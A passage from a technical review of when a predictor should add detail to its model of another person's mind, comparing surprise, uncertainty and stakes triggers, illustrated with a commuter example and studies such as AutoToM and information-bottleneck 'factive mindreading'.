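| Always refine | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Perfect trigger | 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.0194 |
| Trigger that misses 20% of hard queries and fires on 10% of routine ones | 0.0288 | 0.3584 | 0.0453 |
| Trigger that misses 20% of hard queries and fires on 20% of routine ones | 0.0476 | 0.3584 | 0.0631 |

Both imperfect triggers catch the same share of hard queries, but the one that fires on 20% of routine queries does worse than never refining. This is because routine queries are nineteen times as common as hard ones, and each false alarm wastes most of the resources used in a run.

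The break-even point is easy to work out. Refining a hard query saves 1 − 0.198 = 0.802 bits, and refining a routine one wastes 0.198 − 0.01 = 0.188 bits. If the trigger fires on a share r of hard queries and a share f of routine ones, switching beats never refining when

0.05 · r · 0.802 > 0.95 · f · 0.188

which means that r must be at least about 4.5 times f. A trigger that catches 80% of hard queries can afford to fire on just under 18% of routine ones. If only 1% of queries were hard, r would have to be about 23 times f, and the same trigger could afford to fire on only 3.4% of routine queries. So the rarer the hard queries are, the more selective the trigger has to be.

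These figures also leave out the computation needed to run the trigger on every query. Even a perfect trigger saves only 0.0401 bits per query, so it is worth running only if it uses less than about a fifth of the computation of a detailed run. The better of the two imperfect triggers saves 0.0142 bits per query and must use less than about 7%.

### The regress

A trigger that could compare the refined answer with the coarse one would be perfect, but the predictor can get the refined answer only by running the detailed model, which is the computation the trigger is meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues raise a case of this problem when they object to exact scoring of simplified scenes.

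The formula for V(S) needs only the expected benefit, which a predictor can estimate without running the detailed model. But the estimate takes computation too, and a better estimate would take more. Deciding whether the better estimate is worth the extra computation also takes computation, so the regress has no natural end.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues analyse the problem for an agent that can either act or pause to improve its plan. They treat the choice between thinking and acting as a second planning problem, whose states record both the agent's situation and the exact condition of its planning program. They prove that this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than the original one, but their proof constructs it by running the planner to completion and recording every condition the planner passes through. An agent that did this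 would have solved the original problem before deciding whether to think about it. Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning (reasoning about how much to reason) is impractical, so they use approximations instead.

### Approximating the value of refinement

A predictor can sometimes rule out refinement using only its coarse model. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost per computation. If Alice's manager knew what she would do, he would advertise only when she was going to resign, and his expected cost would fall from £300 to £120. Perfect information is therefore worth £180 to him, and if each simulated run costs £1, the best policy averages at most 180 runs.

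A similar bound applies when loss is measured in bits. On a yes-or-no query, refinement can't reduce the loss by more, on average, than the uncertainty in the coarse forecast. A 99% forecast has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so refining it can't save the 0.198 bits needed to justify it. The same is true of any forecast more confident than about 97%. But the bound holds only if the coarse model's confidence is justified. During the rail strike, for example, the habit model might give platform 2 a probability of 99% and be wrong.

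Another approach is to look only a limited number of steps ahead. The simplest version is the myopic rule, which values each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy never stops computing while this rule would continue, so the rule can stop too early but not too late. Suppose the manager's 30% forecast rests on ten past cases, three of which ended in resignation, and each simulated run counts as one more case. A run in which Alice resigns would raise the forecast to 4/11, or 36%. That is still below 40%, so no single run can change his decision, and under the myopic rule he would do none. But two such runs would raise the forecast to 5/12, about 42%, and he would advertise. If he does a second run only when the first ends in resignation, the expected benefit is £1.82 for an average of 1.3 runs, so the plan is worthwhile if a run costs less than about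 £1.40.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the single-step assumption "untenable in general", although their Othello program used it and beat a standard search. Hay and colleagues got better results from a "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time. They also tested a Go program that stopped simulating when an upper bound on the value of another simulation fell below a fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games on a small board against the same program with its usual search.

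Looking further ahead doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues developed an approximation that assumes the next round of thinking will change the estimated cost of each action by no more than the last round did. This one-step rule beat every simpler rule they tried in a simulated world where winds sped the agent up or slowed it down, but it gained little in a world where the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it was thinking. When they extended the lookahead to several rounds, errors accumulated and the approximation performed poorly.

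A system can also learn the value of refinement from experience. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (2022) proposes analysing past problem-solving offline, for use when time is short. Lieder and Griffiths similarly argue that evolution and learning have already found people a good procedure for most decisions, so nobody has to work out the best one on the spot. This stops the regress because the computationally demanding comparison happens in advance and its results serve many later queries. The predictor in the worked example could run its detailed model on a random 1% of queries, whether or not the trigger fired, and record how much the answers changed. The penalty for this extra computation would be about 0.002 bits per query, and after 100,000 queries the predictor would have about 50 hard cases to learn from.

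Chess players provide some evidence that experience can teach people when more thinking is worthwhile. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online games. They estimated the benefit of thinking in each position by comparing the move a chess engine chose after a deep search with the one it chose after a shallow search. Players spent longer on positions where the deep search helped more, and the relationship was stronger among better players. The players could not have run the engine's deep search, so they must have relied on something that takes less computation. But thinking time alone doesn't show whether a player recognised an important position at once or discovered its difficulties while thinking.

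As Chen and colleagues point out, the main weakness of learned estimates is that they don't transfer easily to new tasks. A predictor that has learned when to refine its forecasts of commuters may have no useful estimate the first time it encounters an ambiguous letter.

A predictor can use easily computed cues to decide when to add detail, without estimating the detail's value. These cues tend to appear when added detail would help. One such cue in the Just in Time model is an object near the simulated path. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, used this approach to model people finding their way through mazes. A single model that covered every combination of goals and beliefs took a great deal of computation, because Bayes' rule requires a sum over all of them. Switching between simpler, specialised models took less computation and predicted people's moves better. A cue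 can work well in one setting and badly in another, so a predictor needs to measure how often the cue appears on hard and routine queries of the kind it receives.

None of these methods gives the exact value of adding detail, but a predictor can work without it. The trigger that misses a fifth of hard queries and fires on a tenth of routine ones still reduces the expected loss by about a quarter, not counting the computation the trigger itself uses.

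### Details that can never matter

Some details of an agent don't affect anything the predictor needs to know. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) looks for such details by comparing candidate models of the same agent. In its simulated classroom, a bully decides whether to pick on a victim while another pupil looks on and a teacher may punish them. The bully doesn't know how much weight the teacher gives each of the three pupils' interests. If the weights add up to one and vary in steps of 0.1, he has 66 possible teachers to consider.

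Pynadath and Marsella first merge teachers who would behave identically. Their program works out how each teacher would respond to every combination of the two pupils' actions, and keeps one teacher from each group with the same responses. There are 2,401 possible sets of responses, but only four or five of the 66 teachers remain, depending on the bully's preferences. Most sets never appear because they would make no sense for the teacher. For example, no teacher would punish the bully for behaving well and ignore him when he attacked the victim.

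They then merge teachers who behave differently but give the bully the same payoff. If the real teacher is m and the bully mistakes her for m′, his loss is

EU(best response to m | m) − EU(best response to m′ | m)

where EU( · | m) is his expected utility when the teacher is m. If the loss is zero or negative, he doesn't need a separate model of m. Two teachers might differ only in whether they would punish the onlooker, for instance. If the onlooker laughs at the victim either way, the bully loses nothing by confusing them. This test leaves two to four teachers.

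Accepting a small loss of expected utility can further reduce the number of models needed. Of the 66 types of bully in the experiment, seven needed only one model of the teacher if they accepted a 10% loss, so they didn't have to distinguish between teachers. Another type still needed four models when it accepted a 25% loss.

The same tests can show whether a more detailed model of Alice is necessary. One version of Alice might go to platform 2 out of habit, while another might check the timetable every morning. They behave identically on ordinary days, so a predictor that receives queries only about those days can merge them. It needs to separate them if it also receives queries about days when the timetable changes. If a query is about Alice's thoughts, even two versions that always act alike can require different answers. Pynadath and Marsella allow for such cases with the example of a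 teacher who would rather have her pupils like her than fear her, even if they obey her either way.

Finding equivalent models takes a lot of computation because the program has to solve every candidate before comparing them. This is worthwhile if the predictor does it once and then uses the smaller set of models for many queries. Pynadath and Marsella suggest reducing the work by comparing random samples of models or situations. Zeng et al. (2011), in *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*, compare only part of each agent's plan, since the size of a full plan grows exponentially with the number of steps. They then check how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the point where the comparison ends.

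Sometimes the structure of a problem shows that a detail is irrelevant before anyone simulates it. Russell's Othello program calculates how good a move could become if a later position turned out as well as possible. If the move would still be worse than the current best move, the program skips that position and everything that follows from it. Similarly, if Alice's contract ends on Friday regardless of what she thinks of the letter, her manager needs a replacement and has no reason to simulate her reading it.

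### Agents that cost too much to simulate

The predictor in the worked example had enough computation to do a detailed run for any query. Suppose instead that it has enough for only two detailed runs per hundred queries. Even with a perfect trigger, it would have to leave three of the five hard queries to the coarse model, and its expected loss would rise from 0.0194 to 0.0435 bits. Each run would also mean giving up more, because using it on one hard query would make it unavailable for another. Lieder and Griffiths use λ to represent this kind of forgone value.

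In the extreme case, reproducing an agent's thinking even once would take more computation than the predictor has available. A predictor that can perform a million operations can't reproduce, step by step, a chess program that performs a billion before each move. In Lieder and Griffiths' formula, the detailed model isn't in H, the set of procedures that the system can execute. The predictor then can't add that level of detail, however valuable the answer would be and however good the trigger is.

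A coarse model of such an agent can still be useful. Someone who can't predict a strong chess program's next move can be confident that it will beat a beginner. If the program gives up its queen, she can infer, without working out the moves that follow, that the sacrifice probably works. She has little reason to track the program's beliefs about the position separately from her own, since she has no grounds for expecting it to make a mistake that she would catch. But this model predicts the result of the game much better than the individual moves.

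A predictor that lacks the computing budget to copy an agent's reasoning may still be able to get the same answer with less computation. If Alice multiplies two numbers by repeated addition, a predictor can find her answer with a single multiplication. It might also learn to predict an agent's choices directly from past examples, or run a shortened version of the agent's reasoning. A shortened version can give the wrong prediction, however. If a chess program searches many moves ahead, a three-move search may predict that the program will take a piece that the longer search would reveal as bait.

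## Rules for deciding when to refine a model of an agent

Models of agents have used three main signals to trigger refinement: surprise at the agent's latest action, uncertainty about the answer to the query, and the stakes of a wrong answer. Each takes far less computation than a detailed simulation, but each fails on a predictable kind of query, and all three fail on the morning when Alice misses the notice.

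### Surprise

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Pöppel and Kopp use "satisficing mentalizing" to mean inferring what other people want and believe only as accurately as the situation requires. Their system for modelling people in mazes uses surprise as the trigger for refining a model.

In the study, 122 people recruited online steered a smiley through six small mazes with coloured exits. In one condition, participants saw the whole maze and the exit they had to reach. In another, they saw the whole maze and four exits, but an exit's colour appeared only when the smiley had a clear line of sight to it. In the last, they saw the right exit but only the nearest three squares of the maze. The study produced 687 complete paths.

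The system has three specialised models, all built on the noisy-rationality formula. The simplest assumes that the walker knows where the walls are and which exit is which, so it only has to infer which of the four exits she wants. The uncertain-exits model drops the assumption that she knows which exit is which. The four colours can be arranged in 24 ways, so with four possible goals there are 96 combinations of goal and belief. The hidden-walls model assumes that the walker knows which exit is which but that she treats every square she hasn't seen as open. A full Bayesian model allows for both kinds of ignorance, which gives 192 combinations.

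The switching algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the simplest model.
2. After each move *a*, compute the surprise −log P(a), where P(a) is the probability that the current model gave to that move. Add it to a running total.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold of 20, score the whole path so far under all three specialised models and adopt the one with the lowest total. This may be the current model.
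4. Multiply the threshold by 1.5, so that later re-evaluations come at 30, 45 and 67.5.

With natural logarithms, a move the model gave a 90% probability adds 0.1 to the total, a 50% move adds 0.7, and a 1% move adds 4.6. In *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2018), an earlier paper on the same data, Pöppel and Kopp explain that they based the threshold on the average surprise in part of the data from the condition with nothing hidden. They found that the results were stable across a range of thresholds.

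The switching system had a mean total surprise of 34.2 (lower is better) and took 2.6 milliseconds on average. The full model scored 43.7 and took 33.2 milliseconds, while the simplest model on its own scored 47.8 and took 1.2 milliseconds.

The system never runs the full model. Moving to the uncertain-exits model adds detail, because there are more beliefs to infer, but moving to the hidden-walls model only swaps one assumption for another and takes about the same amount of computation. The experiment is evidence that a few narrow models can replace a broad one. It doesn't test whether a system can use surprise to decide when to run a model that needs much more computation.

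The score of 34.2 also benefits from hindsight, because it measures how well the last model explains the whole path and leaves out the bad predictions that caused the switch. Pöppel and Kopp state that the switching system's total equals that of whichever model it ends on. This is possible only if, after a switch, the system replaces the old model's scores for earlier moves with the new model's. Their head-to-head comparisons confirm this. They count a tie as a win for both sides, so any excess over 100% in two models' combined wins is the share of ties. The switching system tied with the simplest model on 46% of paths, with the uncertain-exits model on 32% and with the hidden-walls model on 22%, which together make up practically all the paths.

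The specialised models would still predict better than the full model without hindsight. A predictor could run all three from the start and average their forecasts, beginning with equal weights and updating them by Bayes' rule. On any path, its total surprise could exceed that of the best of the three by at most ln 3, or 1.1. Its mean score would be at most 35.3, and running the three models would take about 4.1 milliseconds. How much the surprise trigger contributes to real-time prediction has not been measured.

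The full model is also weaker than it needed to be. It considers 48 combinations of beliefs, one of which is the simplest model's assumption that the walker knows everything. If it had tracked the probability of every combination, it could never have scored more than ln 48, or 3.9, worse than the simplest model. In the fully visible mazes it scored 15.3 worse on average, because it keeps separate probabilities for which exit the walker wants and for where she thinks each exit is. When she heads for the top right corner, she reveals that she wants whichever exit she believes is there. Separate probabilities can't record this link between what she wants and what she believes.

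Surprise usually triggers refinement late. In one path from the 2018 paper, a participant searched the four exits in turn. On the 34th move she turned away from an exit she had just inspected. Someone who knew where her exit was would have had no reason to visit that one. The system didn't adopt the uncertain-exits model until the 64th move, because the wrong models still had lower total surprise over the whole path before then.

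The trigger can also fire when nothing is wrong. Where two routes are equally good, even a perfect model gives each move a probability of only one half, so 29 sensible moves are enough to cross the threshold. Pöppel and Kopp therefore tried a second measure,

log(1 + P_max − P(a))

where P_max is the probability of the likeliest move. It is zero whenever the walker takes one of the best moves. But the system then has to compute the probability of every available move, and in the later paper this raised its running time from 2.2 to 4.4 times that of the fastest model.

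### Uncertainty

A system can measure its uncertainty before the agent has done anything. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use this uncertainty to decide how much of a person's mind to model. AutoToM answers questions about what characters in a story or video believe, want or will do next. A language model lists what happened at each step, suggests a few possible values for each hidden mental variable, and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, such as how likely a florist is to use a bunch of roses if she thinks they are fresh. The system then combines these probabilities to get an answer.

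AutoToM gives a model M of the character, used to answer query q, the utility

U(M, q) = −H(P(q | X)) − α · |M|

X stands for the observed events that the model takes into account. H is the entropy of the answer, which is zero when the system is certain and largest when every answer seems equally likely. |M| is the number of hidden mental variables, and α, set at 0.02, is the charge for each one. The search for a model proceeds in four steps:

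1. Take only the last step of the story and the smallest set of variables that seems able to answer the question.
2. Compute the answer and the utility. If the utility is at least −0.693, stop and give the answer.
3. Otherwise, try adding each missing variable: a goal, a belief, an observation, or a belief about somebody else's mind. Keep the one that raises the utility most, and repeat until none raises it.
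4. If the utility is still too low, include the previous step of the story and go back to step 2.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's first model includes her observations and beliefs but not her actions, and it gives each answer a probability of 50%. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the two variables is 0.04, so the utility is −0.733, just below the threshold. AutoToM then adds her goal and takes her action into account. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability that Kavya thinks they are fresh rises to 97% and the utility rises to −0.195.

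The threshold of −0.693 is lenient because it equals minus the entropy of a fair coin. On a question with two possible answers, a model with two hidden variables passes if it gives one answer a probability of at least about 64%.

In February 2025, with GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly on average across five benchmarks. GPT-4o alone scored 63.4%, and a version in which people chose the variables for each benchmark scored 82.7%. The version that Zhang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year also outperformed large reasoning models. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these margins may not hold today. The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, are more useful for judging the trigger, because every version uses the same language model. These are the February figures:

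| Version | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 80.9% | 11,300 |
| Never adds variables | 76.9% | 11,000 |
| Uses only the last step of the story | 68.7% | 7,200 |
| Uses every step of the story | 78.0% | 21,600 |
| Always models observation, belief and goal | 72.0% | 15,000 |

Refining on demand was more accurate than always using either a small model or a large one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant events made the version with every step less accurate. On one benchmark, however, the fixed model scored 79.8% on questions about people looking for objects in an apartment, against 75.5% for the full AutoToM system. Those questions nearly always depend on observation, belief and goal together, and AutoToM may have done worse because it sometimes stopped before including all three.

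The utility formula gives a reason to expect such early stops, because utility rises with confidence whether or not the answer is right. Suppose AutoToM's first model of Kavya had assumed that people believe whatever is true. It might have given 90% to the answer that she thinks the roses are damaged. The entropy would have been 0.33 and the utility about −0.37, so the search would have stopped with the wrong answer. The 50% forecast led to the right answer only because its uncertainty kept the search going.

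Entropy is a good substitute for expected error when a model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. But a coarse model that leaves out something important is often badly calibrated on the queries where the omission matters. Zhang and colleagues list a related limitation of AutoToM, which sometimes fails to identify a relevant mental variable.

Uncertainty can also trigger refinement that doesn't help. If the right probability that Alice resigns over the letter is 50%, adding variables won't make the answer more certain. In that case, AutoToM would go back through the story one step at a time until it reached the beginning.

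### Stakes

The stakes of a query are what a wrong answer would cost. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, propose that stakes affect how far people think about their opponents in a game. Earlier theories treated a player's depth of reasoning as a fixed trait. In theirs it is endogenous, which means that it depends on the player's incentives. The k-th step of reasoning has a cost c(k), which reflects the player's ability and the difficulty of the game, and a value v(k), which depends only on the payoffs. The player stops at the smallest k for which

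c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

In Alaoui and Penta's model, a player compares only the effort and value of the next step of reasoning, because she can't know what she would learn from steps she hasn't thought of yet. Like the myopic rule for valuing computation, this rule can make her stop too early. If the second step is hard but reveals a pattern that makes all the later ones easy, she may never reach them. Alaoui and Penta assume only that players behave as if they did this calculation, not that they do it consciously.

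Their experiment used a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets a bonus of 20 tokens, and if both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. A player who ignores the opponent says 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, the best reply to 20, a second step leads to 18, and so on down to 11. Another version raised the bonus to 80 tokens. The larger bonus doesn't change the best reply to any number or make it harder to work out, so in their theory it raises the value of each step without changing the effort required.

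The players were 120 students in Barcelona, and each token was worth five euro cents, so the bonus rose from €1 to €4. Alaoui and Penta divided the students by field of study or by their score on a reasoning test, and told them which group their opponent came from. They didn't reveal results until the end, so that players couldn't learn from earlier rounds. Among the science students and high scorers, the larger bonus shifted choices towards lower numbers. The shift was significant at the 1% level whether they faced their own group, the other group, or a number that a member of the other group had chosen against an opponent from that same group.

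The numbers players choose are an imperfect measure of how far they reason. In the theory, a player who understands four steps but expects the opponent to take only one will say 18, the same number as someone who can take only two. A larger bonus can also change the best choice without any further reasoning. Suppose a player thinks her opponent has a 45% chance of saying 20 and a 55% chance of saying 17. With a bonus of 20, saying 19 earns 28 tokens on average and saying 16 earns 27. With a bonus of 80, saying 19 earns 55 and saying 16 earns 60, so she should switch to 16 even though her beliefs about the opponent haven't changed. The results fit the theory that higher stakes make people think further, but they don't rule out this simpler explanation for some of the shift.

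For a predictor, higher stakes increase the benefit of refinement without changing the computation it takes. If all the sums in the manager's decision were ten times larger, simulating Alice's deliberation would be worth up to £500 to him instead of £50, but a simulation that couldn't change his decision would still be worth nothing. A trigger based only on stakes will therefore refine the model for important queries that the coarse version already answers well, and won't refine it for unimportant queries that the coarse version gets wrong.

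### The missed notice

Suppose on the morning when the 8:34 moves to platform 5, someone asks at eight o'clock which platform Alice will go to. The predictor uses the coarse model, which assumes she has a goal and knows what the predictor knows. This model assigns a 95% probability to her going to platform 5 and 5% to her going to platform 2 out of habit.

Surprise can't improve this forecast, because Alice hasn't done anything yet. When she turns up on platform 2, the surprise is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Pöppel and Kopp's threshold is 20, which suits a long series of small moves, so she would have to go to platform 2 on seven mornings to reach it. Each ordinary morning, when she goes to the expected platform, adds 0.05, so about 390 ordinary mornings would trigger a re-evaluation even if she never went to platform 2.

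A rule that triggers refinement after any single surprise above 2.5 would work better here. It would still trigger too late for the eight o'clock query, but it could help with the next one. Once Alice is on platform 2, a model that represents her own beliefs can infer that she probably missed the notice and predict that she will run to platform 5.

An uncertainty trigger could refine the model at eight o'clock but would not, because the coarse model's 95% forecast has an entropy of just 0.20. With one hidden variable, Alice's goal, AutoToM's formula gives the coarse model a utility of −0.22, far above the threshold at which refinement stops.

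The system would reject a richer model even if it tried one. In the earlier example, one commuter in five doesn't read such notices, and a model that includes what Alice believes gives platform 2 a probability of 23%. That prediction has an entropy of 0.54, and with two hidden variables the model's utility is −0.58. The formula ranks the coarse model higher because the richer model, though better, makes a less confident prediction. If 23% of commuters in her position do go to platform 2, the coarse model's average surprise will be 0.73 and the richer model's 0.54, so scoring the models against what people actually did would reverse their ranking.

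Whether a stakes trigger fires depends on who is asking. If a friend has to hand Alice her passport on the platform before a flight, an error would be serious, so the trigger would fire even on a morning when the trains were running normally. If someone asked only out of curiosity, the trigger wouldn't fire and a wrong answer would go uncorrected. The stakes also don't indicate which part of Alice's mind the predictor should model in more detail.

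### A cue that comes before the mistake

What went wrong is that the coarse forecast relied on a fact that Alice might not know. The predictor could have checked for this at eight o'clock by running the coarse model twice, once with the new platform and once with the old one. The two runs give platform 2 probabilities of 5% and 95%. A useful cue is the size of that difference multiplied by the chance that Alice lacks the fact:

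0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

The forecast should move by exactly this amount, from 5% to 23%. During the rail strike, the coarse model's forecast also depends heavily on a recent fact, but the strike has been widely reported. If there is only a 1% chance that Alice hasn't heard about it, the cue is 0.009, so the predictor can keep its coarse answer.

The table compares this cue with entropy on four queries before Alice has done anything, so surprise is zero in every row. It assumes that the coarse model is 95% confident about her commute in each case and that she has a 30% chance of resigning over the letter, as in her manager's model.

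| Query | Entropy of the coarse forecast | Cue for a fact she may lack | Would more detail help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 0.20 | 0 | No |
| Strike | 0.20 | 0.009 | Hardly |
| Missed notice | 0.20 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Ambiguous letter | 0.61 | 0 | Possibly |

Entropy picks out the letter, but it can't distinguish the missed notice from an ordinary morning. The cue for missing facts picks out the missed notice but not the letter, because Alice has the letter in front of her and the difficulty is predicting how she will interpret it. A predictor would need both cues.

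When there is only one fact to check, computing the cue requires most of the computation needed to model Alice's beliefs. The cue saves computation when the next level of detail is a long simulation, or when one check can cover many people. The predictor can't test every fact it knows against every person. It could limit the check to facts that affect the forecast, changed recently and were announced in a way people might have missed, such as a notice on a wall. This would catch the platform change but not an old misunderstanding, such as Alice's lifelong belief that her ticket was valid on the express.

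Someone has to think of a cue like this one, or the predictor has to learn it. Pöppel and Kopp suggest training a separate model to predict which of their specialised models will be most useful. For Alice, the training data could be past forecasts grouped by circumstance. The coarse model's 95% forecasts would be right about 95% of the time on ordinary mornings but only 77% of the time after a platform change, and the predictor could learn to refine in the second case. It would need to have seen enough platform changes and checked its forecasts even when it was confident.

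## Whether the best bounded predictor switches

A predictor that learns from its past forecasts could learn to refine after a platform change, but it could also settle on one level of detail and use it for every query. Working out the best policy for a predictor with limited capacity can help show which is likelier, since successful learning should bring the predictor closer to that policy. *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* (Quillien and Taylor-Davies, 2026) provides the most direct formal result, applying resource-rational analysis to predicting what another person will do. It found that the best policy often switches, but this depends on assumptions that many queries about people don't meet.

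### Choosing what to keep

Their method is the information bottleneck. An observer receives evidence X about a person, keeps only a compressed representation Z of it, and uses Z to predict her behaviour Y. An encoder, q(z | x), gives the probability of forming each representation z from each possible set of evidence x. The observer also knows the state of the world, S, because that knowledge is useful for other purposes. The problem is to find the encoder that achieves

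maximum I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the evidence X and the representation Z, the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. A representation that never varies carries 0 bits, and one that exactly records a fair coin toss carries 1. C is the observer's capacity. I(Y; Z | S) is the number of bits by which Z reduces the uncertainty about behaviour Y that remains once the observer knows S.

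On Alice's commute, S would include the platform her train leaves from today. The evidence X would include the platform she last saw it use and whether she has missed a change. On most days, recording "she thinks it is platform 2" would waste capacity, because the train leaves from platform 2 and the observer already knows that. Quillien and Taylor-Davies predicted that an observer with little capacity would instead record whether a person's information is up to date.

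### The hidden-item task

Someone hides an item in box B, chosen at random from N boxes. An actor sees this with probability Pr(A). With probability Pr(D), someone then moves the item, unseen by the actor, to a randomly chosen box, which may be B again. The variables A and D equal 1 if these events happen and 0 if they don't, and S is the box where the item ends up. The observer sees everything and has to predict which box the actor will choose.

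The actor follows the noisy-rationality formula and doesn't suspect a swap. With three boxes, an actor who saw the hiding goes to box B about 91% of the time, while one who didn't see it chooses at random.

In the main example there are three boxes, the actor has a 0.2 chance of seeing the hiding, and the chance of a swap is 0.05. This produces four kinds of situation:

| Situation | Saw the hiding? | Swap? | Frequency | Where the actor usually goes |
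|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes | No | 19% | The box with the item |
| False belief | Yes | Yes, to another box | 0.67% | The original box, now empty |
| Accidentally true belief | Yes | Yes, back to the same box | 0.33% | The box with the item |
| Ignorance | No | Either | 80% | Any box |

An observer with zero capacity has to make the same forecast in all four situations. It gives 44% to the box with the item and 28% to each of the others, which are the average frequencies across the task.

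With a capacity of 0.5, the best observer's representation has only two states. The observer enters one when the actor saw the item being hidden and there was no swap, and predicts that the actor will go to the item. Otherwise it enters the other state and treats all the boxes as about equally likely. The optimisation produced these states without labels, and Quillien and Taylor-Davies call them "knowledge" and "ignorance". They call the strategy factive mindreading, because it relates the actor only to facts. The observer can represent that the actor knows where the item is, but not that she thinks it is somewhere else.

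The task is simple enough to calculate how many bits an error-free version of each strategy needs, and how much of the possible improvement over the zero-capacity forecast it achieves:

| What the observer represents | Bits needed | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Whether the actor knows | 0.70 | 94% |
| Whether she knows, plus her belief after a swap | 0.80 | 100% |
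| Her belief whenever she saw the hiding | 1.04 | 100% |

Tracking knowledge provides most of the benefit because its forecasts are worse only when the actor saw the hiding and a swap followed, which happens in 1% of cases. An observer with a capacity of 0.5 can't reliably track even knowledge, so it sometimes mistakes a knowledgeable actor for an ignorant one.

### A belief that is true by accident

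If someone takes the item out of its box and puts it back while the actor is away, the actor's belief about where it is remains true, but only by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case. The actor will probably go to the right box. An observer with a capacity of 1 predicts this, but the one with a capacity of 0.5 gives each box a probability of about one third. It therefore does worse than the zero-capacity observer, which gives the right box a probability of 44%.

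The observer that tracks knowledge stops treating the actor as knowing where the item is when the item moves, and its representation gives it no way to reverse this when the item returns. If the railway moved the 8:34 to platform 5 overnight and back to platform 2 by morning, such an observer could not predict where Alice would go, even though she would go to platform 2 as usual. More capacity improves the average forecast but can worsen the forecast for a particular query.

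Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite experiments in which chimpanzees and rhesus macaques had similar difficulty. The animals did not reliably predict what someone with an accidentally true belief would do, but they succeeded in closely matched cases where the person had knowledge. The model fits young children less well. When a character has a false belief, three-year-olds tend to predict that she will look in the box that really holds the item, whereas the observer with a capacity of 0.5 has only a slight bias towards that box.

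### When the best policy switches

An observer with enough capacity can predict the actor as well as possible in every situation, but the optimisation still favours the encoder that extracts the least information. Once the observer has established that the actor saw the hiding, it can extract less either by checking for a swap and recording the actor's belief only if there was one, or by recording the belief every time without checking for a swap.

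If *d* is the probability of a swap, checking for one takes h(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d) bits. Recording which of N boxes the actor has in mind takes log₂ N bits. Checking first therefore needs less information when

h(d) + d · log₂ N < log₂ N

With three boxes and a swap probability of 0.05, the left side is 0.37 bits and the right side is 1.58, so switching uses far fewer bits. With a swap probability of 0.5, the left side rises to 1.79, so recording the belief every time is better. The two sides are equal at a swap probability of about 0.39.

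The best encoder can also choose between these strategies at random, so the change is gradual. Suppose there are three boxes and the actor knows where the item is. The most efficient fully accurate encoder then records the actor's belief about 3% of the time when the swap probability is 0.05, 17% when it is 0.25, and always once it reaches two thirds. In an example with two boxes and a swap probability of 0.25, Quillien and Taylor-Davies found that the best observer was more likely to represent such an actor as knowing than as believing.

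Switching has a larger advantage when beliefs take more information to record. With a thousand boxes, a belief takes about 10 bits, and first checking whether it's needed is more efficient even if swaps happen 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to more complicated minds, whose beliefs take more information to describe in full.

### What the result assumes

The observer's evidence includes the swap variable D, so its trigger only has to read D. Without D, the observer could reach full accuracy only by recording the actor's belief every time she saw the hiding, and the best fully accurate policy would no longer switch.

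Predictors of real people usually lack this information. At eight o'clock on the morning of the missed notice, the predictor knows that the platform has changed but not whether Alice knows. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) point out that formal accounts of reasoning about other minds generally treat beliefs as given. In their own account, the observer has to work out what information a person encountered, in what order, from whom, and how credible it was. Working this out for Alice could take more computation than using a belief model once her beliefs are known.

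The observer also knows the state of the world without using any of its capacity. Quillien and Taylor-Davies tested this assumption in control simulations where the observer had to use some capacity to represent where the item was. Factive mindreading disappeared. Observers with limited capacity made less confident versions of the ideal forecast, and they predicted actors with false beliefs as well as actors with knowledge. This makes sense because the actor's choice depends only on whether she saw the hiding and where the item was at that time, so the observer has no reason to use capacity to learn the item's current location.

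This assumption suits a world model better than it suits many other predictors, because a world model's purpose is to represent the world. A system that already tracks every train can use that information to predict Alice. But a system that works out facts only when a query requires them may have to look up today's platform just to predict where she will go. In that case, working out which platform she has in mind could be more direct.

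Another limitation is that the main model counts only the information in Z against the observer's capacity, and assumes that turning Z and S into the best possible forecast uses none. In a preliminary check, Quillien and Taylor-Davies measured the effort of making the forecast by how far it moved from the observer's prediction from S alone. Policies that represented beliefs needed more effort than factive ones, so including it wouldn't reverse their conclusion.

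That check still measures information, though, and a long computation can produce very little of it. If a predictor simulates Alice reading her employer's letter and records only whether she resigns, the record contains at most one bit however long the simulation took, so the information bottleneck would treat a simulation of a thousand steps and one of a trillion alike. The result therefore applies to a predictor that can take in or retain only limited information, and it doesn't directly show what a predictor with limited computing time would do.

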